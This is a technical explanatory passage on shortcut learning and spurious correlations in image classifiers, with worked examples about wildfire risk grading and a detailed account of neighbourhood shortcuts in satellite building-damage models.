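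This is a slight overestimate. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives a more exact version for cues uncorrelated with each other, in which $n r_{\max}^2$ is close to $2\ln m - \ln\ln m$. With the same numbers, it gives 0.06.

When a yes-or-no cue and a yes-or-no label are each split evenly, a correlation of $r$ means that they agree in a fraction $(1+r)/2$ of the images. The correlation of 0.07 that chance alone would produce therefore means agreement in only about 53.5% of the images, whereas the branch rule's 94% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.88. The branch rule must have a systematic cause, such as the choice of houses or the expert's habits.

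More photographs from the same source would weaken the chance correlations but not the systematic one, as with the red trampoline and the solar panels. Four times as many independent images would halve the largest chance correlation and leave the branch rule at 94%.

### Why 3,000 houses can count as 278

Houses in the same neighbourhood often share a builder, a type of vegetation and a level of risk, so they are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 houses come from 60 neighbourhoods of 50, and the labels within each neighbourhood have a correlation of 0.2. Suppose also that a cue, such as the tint of the aerial photograph, is constant within each neighbourhood.

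The tint has only 60 separate chances to match the labels, one for each neighbourhood, and each match depends on the neighbourhood's average label. If the 50 labels in a neighbourhood were independent, high and low grades would largely cancel out and their average would stay close to the overall average. Because those labels tend to rise and fall together, the neighbourhood averages vary more, which gives the tint more opportunity to match them by chance.

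The design effect measures how much more they vary. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which deals with students taught in groups, gives the formula as $1+\rho(k-1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within a group and $k$ is the size of the group. Here it comes to

$$1 + 0.2 \times (50-1) = 10.8, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3000}{10.8} \approx 278.$$

For this kind of cue, the 3,000 houses give about as much information as 278 independent ones, so each neighbourhood of 50 counts as fewer than five. Replacing 3,000 with 278 in the earlier formula raises the largest chance correlation among 1,000 such cues from 0.07 to about 0.22, which corresponds to 61% agreement with the labels.

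The result depends heavily on how alike the neighbours are. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that, for patients grouped by medical practice, the effective sample size is the number of patients if those in the same practice are no more alike than any others, and the number of practices if they are identical. If the labels were identical within each of the 60 neighbourhoods, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.48. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) reports simulations with 60 observations, in which the largest correlation between unrelated variables rose when the number of variables increased from 800 to 6,400. The formula predicts a rise from about 0.47 to 0.54.

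Photographing more houses in the same neighbourhoods barely helps. Adding another 50 houses in each neighbourhood would double the labelled set to 6,000 but raise the effective sample only from 278 to 288. If the developers photographed the same number of additional houses in 60 new neighbourhoods instead, the effective sample would double to 556 and the chance correlation would fall to about 0.16.

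A random hold-out set won't expose these links either. On average, a 300-house test set would contain five houses from each neighbourhood, with the same tint as the training houses from that neighbourhood and similar labels. Developers would have to hold out whole neighbourhoods to catch the problem. The full correction applies only to cues that are constant within a neighbourhood. Trampolines vary from one house to the next, so the effective sample for them stays close to 3,000.

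### Experiments that change the size of the labelled set

Dharmasiri and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of Waterbirds, with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds where possible. They kept the number of training steps the same, so models trained on smaller subsets did not get less training. For comparison, they built subsets that balanced matching and conflicting backgrounds as closely as the data allowed.

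| Training images (approximate) | Random subset: worst group / average | Balanced subset: worst group / average |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 44.7% / 95.3% | 89.0% / 92.2% |
| 480 | 40.5% / 95.3% | 88.6% / 95.6% |
| 1,920 | 58.2% / 96.6% | 83.3% / 97.7% |
| 2,880 | 67.3% / 97.3% | 77.6% / 98.0% |

With random subsets, a twelvefold increase in images added only 2 points to average accuracy but almost 23 points to worst-group accuracy. The average weights each group by its share of the original training set, so the rare conflicting cases hardly affect it. The dip at 480 images suggests that individual figures are uncertain by several points.

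The balanced column shows that the number of images matters less than which images they are. A random set of 240 contains only about a dozen conflicting cases, while the balanced set is nearly half conflicting cases. Training on those 240 balanced images gave better worst-group accuracy than training on 2,880 random ones. The advantage shrinks in the larger sets because Waterbirds has few conflicting cases to add (only 56 waterbirds on land) and no image appears twice.

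Results were less regular on other image sets. On a set of city and country cars, where the background was the misleading cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 21.6% to 48.8% between the smallest and largest random subsets, while average accuracy stayed near 89%. On a blond-hair recognition task, where the misleading cue was the person's gender, worst-group accuracy rose, fell and rose again.

FireRisk also gives results for different training-set sizes, but only as overall scores. Reducing the training set from about 70,000 images to 14,000 lowered the best model's accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. These scores don't show whether the size of the training set changed which cues the model used.

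Experiments that vary the strength of the link show more directly how much conflicting cases help. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the standard Waterbirds dataset with a version in which every training background matches its bird, leaving no conflicting cases. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 64.9% on the standard version and 46.4% on the matched version. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) likewise found, on simpler prediction tasks, that models became more robust as researchers added more examples that broke the link.

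A model may start to misuse a cue well before it loses the ability to classify images without it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set, then put the same patch on pictures of ships. The model soon began to classify the patched ships as dogs, but it still recognised dogs without a patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. A test on unpatched dog pictures would therefore have missed the problem for most of the experiment.

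The evidence on how strong a link must be to cause trouble is weaker. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests methods for preventing shortcuts, using test data where the link between cue and label is reversed. On an artificial set of handwritten digits, these methods helped little more than ordinary training when up to 85% of the training images with the cue also had the matching label. At 95%, most methods improved the ranking of positive over negative cases by about 5 to 10 points. The pattern on eye scans was similar but stronger. This suggests that ordinary training relied on the cue more heavily at 95% than at 85%, although the benefit also depends on the method and the cue. If the same pattern holds for houses, the branch rule's 94% is high enough for prevention to be worth the effort.

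## Why training settles on the easier cue

In the earlier comparison, the branch rule matched more of the expert's labels than an error-prone reading of roofs and decks did. But a model can also follow the branches when some feature of the deck or roof would have predicted every label correctly. Training changes the weights in small steps, in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and a cue that is easy to read often reduces the error faster than a better feature that is hard to read.

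### The first training step

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analyse a model with only two inputs in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their set-up can represent the branch rule. The label $y$ is +1 for a high-risk house and −1 for a low-risk one. The expert feature $e$ always equals $y$. The cue $c$ equals $3y$ for 94% of houses and $-3y$ for the other 6%. The 3 means that the encoder's output responds three times as strongly to the branches as to the expert feature. The model computes $w_e e + w_c c$ and grades the house high-risk if the sum is positive. Both weights start at zero.

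At that point a logistic model gives every house an even chance of being high-risk, so every house pulls on the weights equally hard. Each weight moves in proportion to the average of the label times the input:

$$\Delta w_e \propto 1, \qquad \Delta w_c \propto (0.94 - 0.06) \times 3 = 2.64.$$

To produce a score, the model multiplies each weight by its input, so the cue's size counts a second time. The cue contributes $2.64 \times 3 = 7.92$ units to the output for every unit from the expert feature. When the two conflict, their signs are opposite, so the total is $1 - 7.92 = -6.92$ and the model gets the house wrong. If the cue had been the same size as the expert feature, it would have contributed only 0.88 units, and the model would have graded every house correctly after one step.

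More training eventually corrects the mistake. With a learning rate of 0.1, the conflicting cases stay wrong for nearly 200 steps, while accuracy stays at 94%. In the long run, the cue's contribution levels off at about 1.4. The expert feature's contribution keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time, so it would take about 20 million steps to reach ten times the cue's. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's relative influence declines at this logarithmic rate in a wider class of tasks, and more slowly when the cue matches more of the labels.

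Real training runs are short by comparison. Twenty-five passes through 3,000 photographs in batches of 32 take about 2,350 steps. After that many steps at a learning rate of 0.001, which *SatDINO* used for its linear probe, a model trained on this example with plain gradient descent would still get the conflicting cases wrong.

### Gradient starvation

The model learns the expert feature slowly because the cue leaves little error for it to learn from. In a logistic model, each photograph changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. That probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.05 once the model is 95% sure of the right answer. The model soon becomes fairly sure about the 94% of houses where the cue agrees with the label, and those houses then change the weights very little.

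By the fortieth step of the example, the weight on the expert feature is growing at a fifth of its initial speed and has reached about half the value it would have in a model without access to the cue. Half of this growth comes from the conflicting cases, which are only 6% of the houses. If the labelled set had no conflicting cases, the weight would hardly be growing by this step.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. If $s_1$ is the strength of one feature in the training data and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to another, the first feature starves the second when

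$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening one feature leaves the network less responsive to the other. They prove that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. To explain the consequence, they use the example of a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so it has no reason to learn chess.

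They also tested the idea on 162,000 celebrity portraits. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on the worst group. They then added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident, so photographs it already fits well continue to influence the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%, and average accuracy fell to 91.6%. The theory predicts this result, although this version of the penalty had four settings to tune.

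An experiment with coloured digits suggests why the penalty works. The network still used colour when colour was the only cue, but it had also learned the digits' shapes and usually relied on shape when the two conflicted. The experiment is weaker evidence of starvation itself, because a quarter of its labels were deliberately wrong. Colour therefore predicted the training labels better than shape did, and even an ideal learner would have used it.

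Recent experiments support the idea that the early training steps matter most. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes small networks trained to name four shapes, each usually filled with its own texture. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network was right on 89.4% of images with the usual pairing but only 5.6% of images with a conflicting texture. When the textures were random early in training, those figures became 87.7% and 81.2%. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images at the start helped less, because the texture still predicted the label.

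But starvation may not be the whole explanation. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, studied convolutional networks trained on small photographs with an added patch. They report that a key reason accuracy fell is that the networks forgot features unrelated to the patch. This differs from starvation, in which a network never properly learns those features in the first place.

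### What makes a cue easy

In the worked example, the cue's size alone made it easy to learn. Cues in images can also be easy for other reasons. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how complicated a boundary each feature needs to separate the classes. They built artificial datasets in which one input separated the two classes with a single cut. The other inputs needed several cuts because the classes alternated in bands. Every input predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the single-cut input, and shuffling all the others had no effect on their answers.

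The researchers then made the simple input less reliable, so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, and left the banded inputs perfectly predictive. Fully connected networks still relied only on the simple input and reached about 95% accuracy on test data, even after a search over training settings. Without that input, the same networks reached 100%. This tendency of standard training to find simple rules is called simplicity bias, and here it lowered accuracy even on test data from the same source as the training data. An ordinary hold-out test would show the 95% accuracy but not that 100% was possible.

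A photograph of a house is unlikely to contain seven alternating bands, so Shah and colleagues also made a more natural dataset. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use. The digit always matched the label in this dataset, so ignoring the vehicle didn't reduce the networks' accuracy until someone changed the pairing.

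Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three types of network on images of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label equally well. They then tested the networks on new combinations of these cues to see which one each had adopted. All three had adopted colour, and two did no better than chance when the correct answer depended on any other cue. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks used size instead.

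The order matched a rough measure of complexity. The researchers looked for the smallest network of one type that could memorise the labels from each cue alone. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that many more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. This suggests that hiding the greenness of the trees in aerial photographs may only lead the model to use the next easiest cue, such as the size of the plot.

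Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that these experiments partly mix. *Predictivity* is how often a cue matches the label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. Some reliance on a cue is reasonable if the cue adds information, so they compared each network's reliance with that of the statistically best classifier. In artificial data with 3,200 training examples, networks relied too much on a cue that matched 85% of labels and too little on one that matched 90% when the less predictive cue's signal was 64 times as strong.

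Much smaller differences mattered in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label, and made the circle four times as large. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied too much on the circle even when the square's colour predicted the label more reliably. On photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy where the bird and the background suggested different labels.

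The imbalance is similar for a wildfire model. In a photograph 42 metres across, a 20-square-metre deck takes up about 1% of the pixels, while tree canopy can take up half. The canopy is also roughly one colour, but the model has to distinguish a deck from a patio or a shed roof.

Linear models showed little of this bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it. The linear model in the worked example does show the bias, probably because of a difference in training time, since it also recovers if it trains for long enough. The two properties are also not entirely separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rose when it matched the label more often, so a biased choice of photographs could make a cue easier to learn as well as more useful.

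### When longer training doesn't help

If training continues, the two-input model comes to rely mainly on the expert feature, because that one number separates all the houses cleanly. Real features are messier, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger set of images, probably because the larger set contains more odd examples. With prolonged training, a linear classifier tends towards the smallest weights that still put every training example on the right side by a fixed margin. When features are messy, that solution can give some weight to the cue.

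Take the 3,000 houses again, of which 180 conflict with the branch rule. Separating all 3,000 by their roofs and decks would take large weights. The classifier can get away with smaller ones by using the branches for the 2,820 agreeing houses and adding just enough weight on other features to correct the remaining 180. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. For a cue of size 1, they show that its weight satisfies

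$$w_{\text{cue}} \ge 1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\text{conflict}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert}},$$

where $\lVert w_{\text{conflict}} \rVert$ is the size of the weights needed to separate only the conflicting cases without the cue, and $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ the size needed to separate everything. If the first is a sixteenth of the second, the cue's weight is at least 0.5. The bound gives no information once the ratio exceeds a quarter.

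They call the slow recovery in the worked example statistical skew. It depends only on how common the conflicting cases are. To isolate it, they made two versions of each image in a set, one with an agreeing cue and one with a conflicting cue. They then duplicated the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Copies add no new examples to separate, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue.

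A larger model can make the geometric problem worse because it can memorise more of the conflicting cases. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested this on the Waterbirds images with a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 as the encoder. They varied the head's size from 1 to 10,000 random combinations of the encoder's outputs, and weighted the training images so that rare groups counted as much as common ones. The best head used 90 combinations and got 26.6% of the worst group wrong. Heads large enough to fit every training image got at least 42.4% of that group wrong, even though their average error was lower.

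The same thing happened in a simulation with 3,000 training points and a cue that matched 90% of labels, where worst-group error rose from 28.5% in the best small model to about 55% in the largest. Larger models had lower worst-group error only when the cue was uninformative or the groups were balanced. But these comparisons all gave extra weight to the rare groups. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on those groups, so a smaller head alone is unlikely to be enough.

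### Numerical scores

Most of this research concerns yes-or-no labels. A model that predicts a risk score usually minimises the squared error instead, and the final weights then have an exact formula. Suppose the head has two inputs, a cue $c$ and an expert feature $e$, and rescale both inputs and the score $y$ to have the same spread. If $r$ stands for the correlation between two of them, the least-squares weight on the cue is

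$$w_c = \frac{r_{cy} - r_{ce}\, r_{ey}}{1 - r_{ce}^2}.$$

The subtraction removes the part of the cue's correlation with the score that the expert feature already explains. Swapping $c$ and $e$ gives the weight on the expert feature. With $r_{cy} = 0.7$, $r_{ey} = 0.6$ and $r_{ce} = 0.5$, the weights are $0.40/0.75 = 0.53$ for the cue and $0.25/0.75 = 0.33$ for the expert feature.

The expert feature may get the smaller weight only because the encoder measures it inaccurately. Suppose the feature is the amount of combustible material against the walls, and the encoder's measurement has a correlation of 0.75 with the true amount, with errors unrelated to the trees or the score. The true amount would then have a correlation of 0.8 with the score and 0.67 with the cue. A head that received the true amount would give it a weight of 0.60 and the cue 0.30, so the noise in the measurement is enough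 to reverse which of the two gets the larger weight.

A cue can gain weight even when it has no effect on the score. If the expert graded only on combustible material, and tree distance had a correlation of 0.7 with that material, the weight on tree distance would be zero with a perfect reading of the material but 0.42 with the noisy one.

Longer training can't correct these weights, because they are already the best linear fit to the labels. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for models with many inputs, where relying on a spurious correlation can reduce error on test data from the same source.

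### Whether the type of network matters

Transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another, have replaced convolutional networks in many image encoders. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2025) added artificial shortcuts to four standard collections of small images and compared three kinds of network. Transformers relied on the shortcuts most, simple fully connected networks less, and convolutional networks least. Transformers without information about each patch's position did worst and, according to Suhail and colleagues, made almost no use of the images' real content.

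That ranking may not hold for other cues. In the 2026 experiments with shapes and textures, a small transformer given ordinary training was correct on 3.8% of conflicting images, close to the convolutional network's 5.6%. The networks that ignored the cars and trucks in Shah and colleagues' images were all convolutional. Switching to a convolutional encoder might reduce the use of some shortcuts, but none of these results suggests it would prevent them.

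Suhail and colleagues found that higher learning rates made networks rely more on shortcuts, while *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports the opposite. A developer would have to test both higher and lower rates on cases where the shortcut and the intended cue conflict.

### What a pretrained encoder changes

Most of these networks started from random weights, but a developer with 3,000 photographs would normally use a pretrained encoder. Pretraining has already determined which properties of a photograph are easy to read. If many of the encoder's output values vary with canopy colour and only a few respond to a deck, and weakly, then canopy colour is the size-3 cue from the worked example before the developer adds any labels. Training a head on a frozen encoder can't change this. Fine-tuning can, but it starts from the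 same output values and uses the same labels.

Pretraining should help when it makes the expert features easier to read. In the regression example, raising the correlation of the encoder's reading from 0.75 to 1 cut the cue's weight from 0.53 to 0.30. Retraining only the head on better-chosen photographs can work for the same reason, since the encoder may already represent the deck even if the first head did not use it.

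Experiments with smaller encoders give little support to the hope that a large enough encoder would eliminate the problem. The heads that Sagawa and colleagues trained on a pretrained encoder still failed on at least a quarter of the examples in the worst-performing group. Hermann and colleagues report that image backgrounds had the same effect on networks pretrained on ImageNet as on networks trained from scratch.

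Pretrained networks can also have shortcuts. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) examines publicly available convolutional and transformer models for reliance on small sets of spatial frequencies, which are scales of fine or coarse detail. For some subjects, a model recognised images reduced to those frequencies about as well as complete images. This reliance was sometimes harmless or even useful on unfamiliar images, but on one set of altered images the models generally did worse on the subjects with shortcuts.

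All of these encoders are small by current standards and were trained on far fewer images than DINOv2, so the results may overstate the problem for newer ones. The evidence on DINOv2 is indirect. It reportedly has low sensitivity to camera traces, which should remove some cues, but Sombekke and colleagues' test with blacked-out buildings suggests that it still encodes useful cues from the surroundings. A stronger encoder probably represents both the trees and the deck better. A direct test would train the same head on small and large encoders, using one labelled set with a known cue, and compare their worst-group accuracy.

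Even if the encoder captured everything in the photograph perfectly, the cue would still get some weight whenever it carried information that the visible expert features lacked. In the regression example, that weight is 0.30. For houses, the missing information could be the vent mesh.

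## Shortcuts found in models that read satellite and aerial images

After an earthquake or a hurricane, satellite photographs help relief workers find damaged buildings. A building damage model compares photographs from before and after the disaster and grades each building. Neighbouring buildings usually suffer similar damage, so a model can get most grades right by looking at the damage nearby. In *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models for this shortcut. Their experiments can demonstrate it because they changed only a building's surroundings.

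### Damaged buildings in intact streets

All nine models learned from xBD, the standard collection for this task, which has about 850,000 building outlines from 19 disasters. Each building has one of four grades, from no damage to destroyed. For the 53,850 buildings in the test set, Guo and colleagues compared each building's grade with those of its neighbours, meaning the other buildings within 64 pixels, or about 30 metres. For 43,056 buildings, at least three-quarters of the neighbours had the same grade. Copying the neighbours' most common grade would therefore give the right answer for at least 91% of the buildings that have neighbours.

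Only 3.6% of the test buildings were clear conflicting cases. Of these, 704 were damaged buildings among mostly intact ones, 544 were intact buildings among mostly damaged ones, and 694 were damaged buildings whose damaged neighbours mostly had a different grade.

The models gave the right grade 94–96% of the time when a building matched its neighbours. They correctly identified only 50–68% of isolated damaged buildings and 57–78% of isolated intact ones. Models that did better on one of these groups tended to do worse on the other, so the average of the two percentages stayed between 61% and 67% for every model.

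The overall score used by Guo and colleagues did not reveal these errors. It was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four grades so that rare grades count as much as common ones. The winning entry from xView2, a public contest on the xBD images, had the highest macro-F1, at 0.822, but came fifth on the isolated buildings. Two of the models receive each building's outline as an input, which specifies exactly which building to grade, but they averaged 67% on the isolated buildings, barely better than the rest.

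### Moving a building without changing its pixels

Isolated damage might simply be harder to see. To separate that explanation from the shortcut, Guo and colleagues cut buildings out of the test images, each with a 4-pixel rim, and pasted them onto empty plots in other test images, in both the "before" and "after" photographs. Every plot had at least four labelled buildings nearby, either all intact or all badly damaged. The researchers moved 500 damaged buildings into intact surroundings and 500 intact buildings into damaged surroundings, and reported results for disasters other than floods.

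When the researchers pasted intact buildings among damaged ones, the models classified 73–87% of them as damaged. When they pasted damaged buildings among intact ones, the models classified only 11–23% of them as damaged. When the researchers erased the pasted building and filled in the gap, the models classified 56–89% of the empty plots in damaged surroundings as damaged.

These figures cover seven of the nine models. The paper's conclusion extends the finding to the other two, which use building outlines, but its results table has no relocation figures for them. The evidence for those two is their poor performance on real isolated buildings.

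When buildings were pasted from intact areas into damaged ones, and the reverse, the model's errors matched the new neighbours in both directions. The model might have treated a visible seam around a pasted building as damage, but a seam cannot easily explain why it labelled damaged buildings "intact" when they were pasted into intact areas.

The researchers trained another model on tight crops that show only the building and its 4-pixel rim. It classified 90–91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, and only 4–5% of the moved intact ones. Moving a building hardly changes its crop, so the model's answers were bound to be stable. They were also usually right, which shows that the building's own pixels contained enough information to tell damaged buildings from intact ones.

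The tight-crop model still missed 38–46% of real destroyed buildings in intact streets, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed streets. This model cannot base its predictions on neighbouring buildings, so isolated damage must also be hard to detect for another reason. Guo and colleagues suggest that such damage is rare in the training data and may lack the spread of debris typical of a flattened district. The nine models' 50–68% detection rate therefore reflects both the shortcut and this additional difficulty, while the relocation test isolates the shortcut.

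xBD is more than 200 times the size of a 3,000-house labelled set. Its training images contain 4,742 isolated damaged buildings, so it has more conflicting cases of this one type than the invented county has photographs. The shortcut persisted anyway. As with the solar panels, extra photographs from the same source mostly repeat the correlation. Guo and colleagues did not vary the number of training images, so their study can't show whether a smaller set would have made the models rely on the neighbours even more.

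The shortcut matters most where damage is scattered. In the xBD disasters other than floods, 10% of damaged buildings stand in mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in İslahiye, a Turkish town heavily damaged by the February 2023 earthquakes.

### Why floods are an exception

xBD takes its grades from a standard called the Joint Damage Scale, under which water around a building counts as damage even if the roof and walls look untouched. A model that looks at the surroundings of a flooded house is therefore following the definition of the label. Hiding the surroundings lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 on floods, compared with 0.01 on other disasters.

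The scale also counts a nearby volcanic flow as minor damage, so the exception that Guo and colleagues make only for floods should arguably cover some eruptions too.

### Adding evidence from the building itself

Guo and colleagues kept the existing models unchanged and added two specialised networks, which they call experts. Both use a ResNet-50 encoder, a larger version of ResNet-18, and each trains in under an hour on one graphics processor.

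The tight-crop expert receives an enlarged picture of the building, with everything more than 4 pixels outside its outline blacked out. The swap-trained expert receives a wider crop. For half of its training examples, the researchers replaced the surroundings with those of another building from the same disaster and kept the original label. Half of the replacement surroundings came from damaged buildings, so the surroundings in the swapped examples no longer reliably predict the label. The researchers blended the edges to keep the model from detecting swaps by their seams, and they sampled real conflicting cases five times as often as other buildings.

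To grade building $x$, the method adds the logarithms of the probabilities that the three models give to each grade $c$, and picks the grade with the highest total:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log p_k(c \mid x).$$

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so this method is called a product of experts. Suppose there are only two grades, and the existing model gives an isolated building a 10% chance of being damaged, the tight-crop expert 98% and the swap-trained expert 40%. The product for "damaged" is $0.10 \times 0.98 \times 0.40 = 0.039$, and for "intact" it is $0.90 \times 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.011$. One very confident model can outweigh two less confident ones, as it does here, where the method grades the building as damaged although the other two models lean towards intact. A plain average of the probabilities would narrowly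 favour intact.

| | Existing models alone | With the two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.786–0.822 | 0.796–0.825 |
| Isolated damaged buildings detected | 50.4–67.9% | 58.5–65.5% |
| Isolated intact buildings recognised as intact | 57.4–77.6% | 68.1–79.9% |
| Intact buildings classified as damaged after moving among damaged ones (seven models) | 73–87% | 27–44% |
| Damaged buildings still classified as damaged after moving among intact ones (seven models) | 11–23% | 42–54% |

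On real buildings, the models improved mostly by classifying fewer intact buildings as damaged. Three models detected slightly fewer isolated damaged buildings than before. The combined method still missed about half of the damaged buildings that the researchers moved into intact streets.

Combining any three models tends to help, so Guo and colleagues ran a control with three ordinary crop classifiers. The control improved macro-F1 about as much as their method did, but its average on isolated buildings stayed at 67%, compared with 70% for their method. Using the two experts without the existing model raised that average to 72%, but macro-F1 was 1.4 points lower than with the full combination because the two experts discarded useful information about the neighbourhood.

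The method needs an accurate outline of every building. Someone also has to specify whether the disaster is a flood, because the method uses only the existing model on floods. Without that rule, the experts lowered the flood scores of five of the nine models by up to 0.04. The experts also barely improved detection of isolated damage in radar images, which stayed at 7–11%.

Replacing ResNet-50 with a larger encoder, a version of DINOv3 pretrained on satellite images, raised the average on isolated buildings across the nine models from 69.0% to 70.2%. The existing models alone averaged 64.9%.

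One older remedy helped a model pass a test for a shortcut without removing the shortcut. xFBD, a synthetic dataset from 2022, consists of images taken before the 2018 earthquake in Palu, Indonesia, with a single damaged building blended into each intact scene. Seven of the nine models detected only 1–6% of these pasted buildings, or 13–39% with the two experts. A crop classifier retrained on such composites detected 88%, but its average on real isolated buildings went from 66.9% to 66.6%, so it had apparently learned what the composites look like.

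Guo and colleagues also tested three of the models on İslahiye, a town that was not in the training data. All three found more of the destroyed buildings with the experts than without them. ChangeOS went from 1% to 32%, and the other two went from just over 30% to just over 40%. These percentages are rough because only 72 of the labelled buildings in the town were destroyed.

### Predicting which houses will burn

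A damage model should assess what happened to one building, but a model that predicts which houses will burn can reasonably use information about neighbouring buildings. In *GraphFire-X*, Esparza, Battal and Mostafavi (2025) criticise wildfire models that treat buildings as isolated, because fire spreads between them. Changing a house's surroundings could therefore change the correct answer, so the relocation test would need modification. Existing studies of burned houses used weaker checks, so any shortcuts in their models are only suspected.

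In the workshop paper *A table is worth a thousand pictures*, Higuera-Mendieta, Wen and Burke (2023) used aerial photographs taken before the fires to predict which of about 8,000 Californian houses would burn. Their models combined an image encoder with a text encoder. For each test photograph, they wrote two descriptions of the house or the weather that differed only in whether the house had burned, and the model chose the better match. They fine-tuned the models on only 500 of the training examples, fewer than in most of the labelled sets discussed so far.

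The photograph alone gave an F1 of 0.689. Adding text about the house, such as its age, location, elevation and slope, raised F1 to between 0.81 and 0.87, depending on the text encoder. Adding text about fire weather instead, such as temperature and wind, lowered F1 to between 0.59 and 0.64.

The image-only score is hard to judge because the poster doesn't specify which kind of F1 it uses. The set had about 5,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples. If the positives are the burned houses, a model that always answered "burned" would get an F1 of 0.77 for that class, but only 0.38 as an average over both classes.

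Location is the most worrying of the added features because a model could use it to predict a house's outcome from what happened to its neighbours, without learning anything about roofs or decks. The comparison of text inputs shows that the house features helped as a group, but not how much of the improvement came from location. The researchers split the houses 70/15/15 into training, evaluation and validation sets, and report no test on a fire absent from the training data.

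Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues offer only heat maps for the photographs, showing the areas that influenced the prediction, with a circle of about 30 feet to mark the defensible space. A heat map can suggest that something near the house mattered, but it can't show whether the model used the tree, the deck under it or the dry grass beside it. The researchers did not test this by hiding or altering any of them.

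In a later master's thesis, *Multi-Scale Modeling of Building Vulnerability in Wildfire*, Wirth (2026) trained convolutional networks on images with extents of 15, 30 and 60 metres to predict which buildings would be destroyed in eight severe fires in California's Sierra Nevada. The networks did very well on the fires in the training data, but at all three extents they failed to predict which buildings other fires would destroy.

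This makes a shortcut more plausible, because a network could learn to recognise the parts of a particular burned area where most buildings were lost. Real differences between fires, such as wind strength, could have the same effect. Zooming in on the building did not solve the problem, so the distant surroundings can't be the only cause.

### Overgrown power lines

For *Slash or burn*, Park, Rajabi and Weber (2021) collected 1,320 photographs, a labelled set typical of a small project, to find places where trees had grown too close to power lines. Most of the photographs came from Google Street View. The classifier sorted them into three classes: no power equipment, equipment without overgrown vegetation, and equipment with it. The best single model, a pretrained VGG11 network, classified 80.15% of the test images correctly, compared with about 50% for always choosing the most common class.

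The researchers' sampling method could have created spurious correlations. To save labelling time, they looked for streets that mostly belonged to one class, downloaded images at regular intervals along them, and then corrected the labels by hand. The width of a road, the style of its houses or the weather on the day the camera car passed could therefore predict the class. They split the data into training and test sets by image rather than by street, so photographs of the same street probably appeared in both.

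A shortcut is most likely in the overgrown class. Well-maintained lines are rarely overgrown, and the researchers found only 93 examples, even after searching separately for pictures of equipment that had caught fire, fallen over or needed trimming. They acknowledge that some of these pictures have a completely different perspective and zoom. A model could learn that an unusual camera angle means "overgrown" and still do well on a test set with the same mixture of sources.

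To miss as few dangerous lines as possible, Park and colleagues trained another network, ResNet-18, with a heavier penalty for errors on the overgrown class and combined the votes of ten saved versions. This method found 16 of the 18 overgrown test images, but it also raised 13 false alarms and had a lower overall accuracy of about 76%. The 18 images include mirrored copies, so they probably show only nine different scenes. Many of the false alarms showed a lot of vegetation, which could mean either that the model responds to greenery or that it misjudges the distance between branches and wires.

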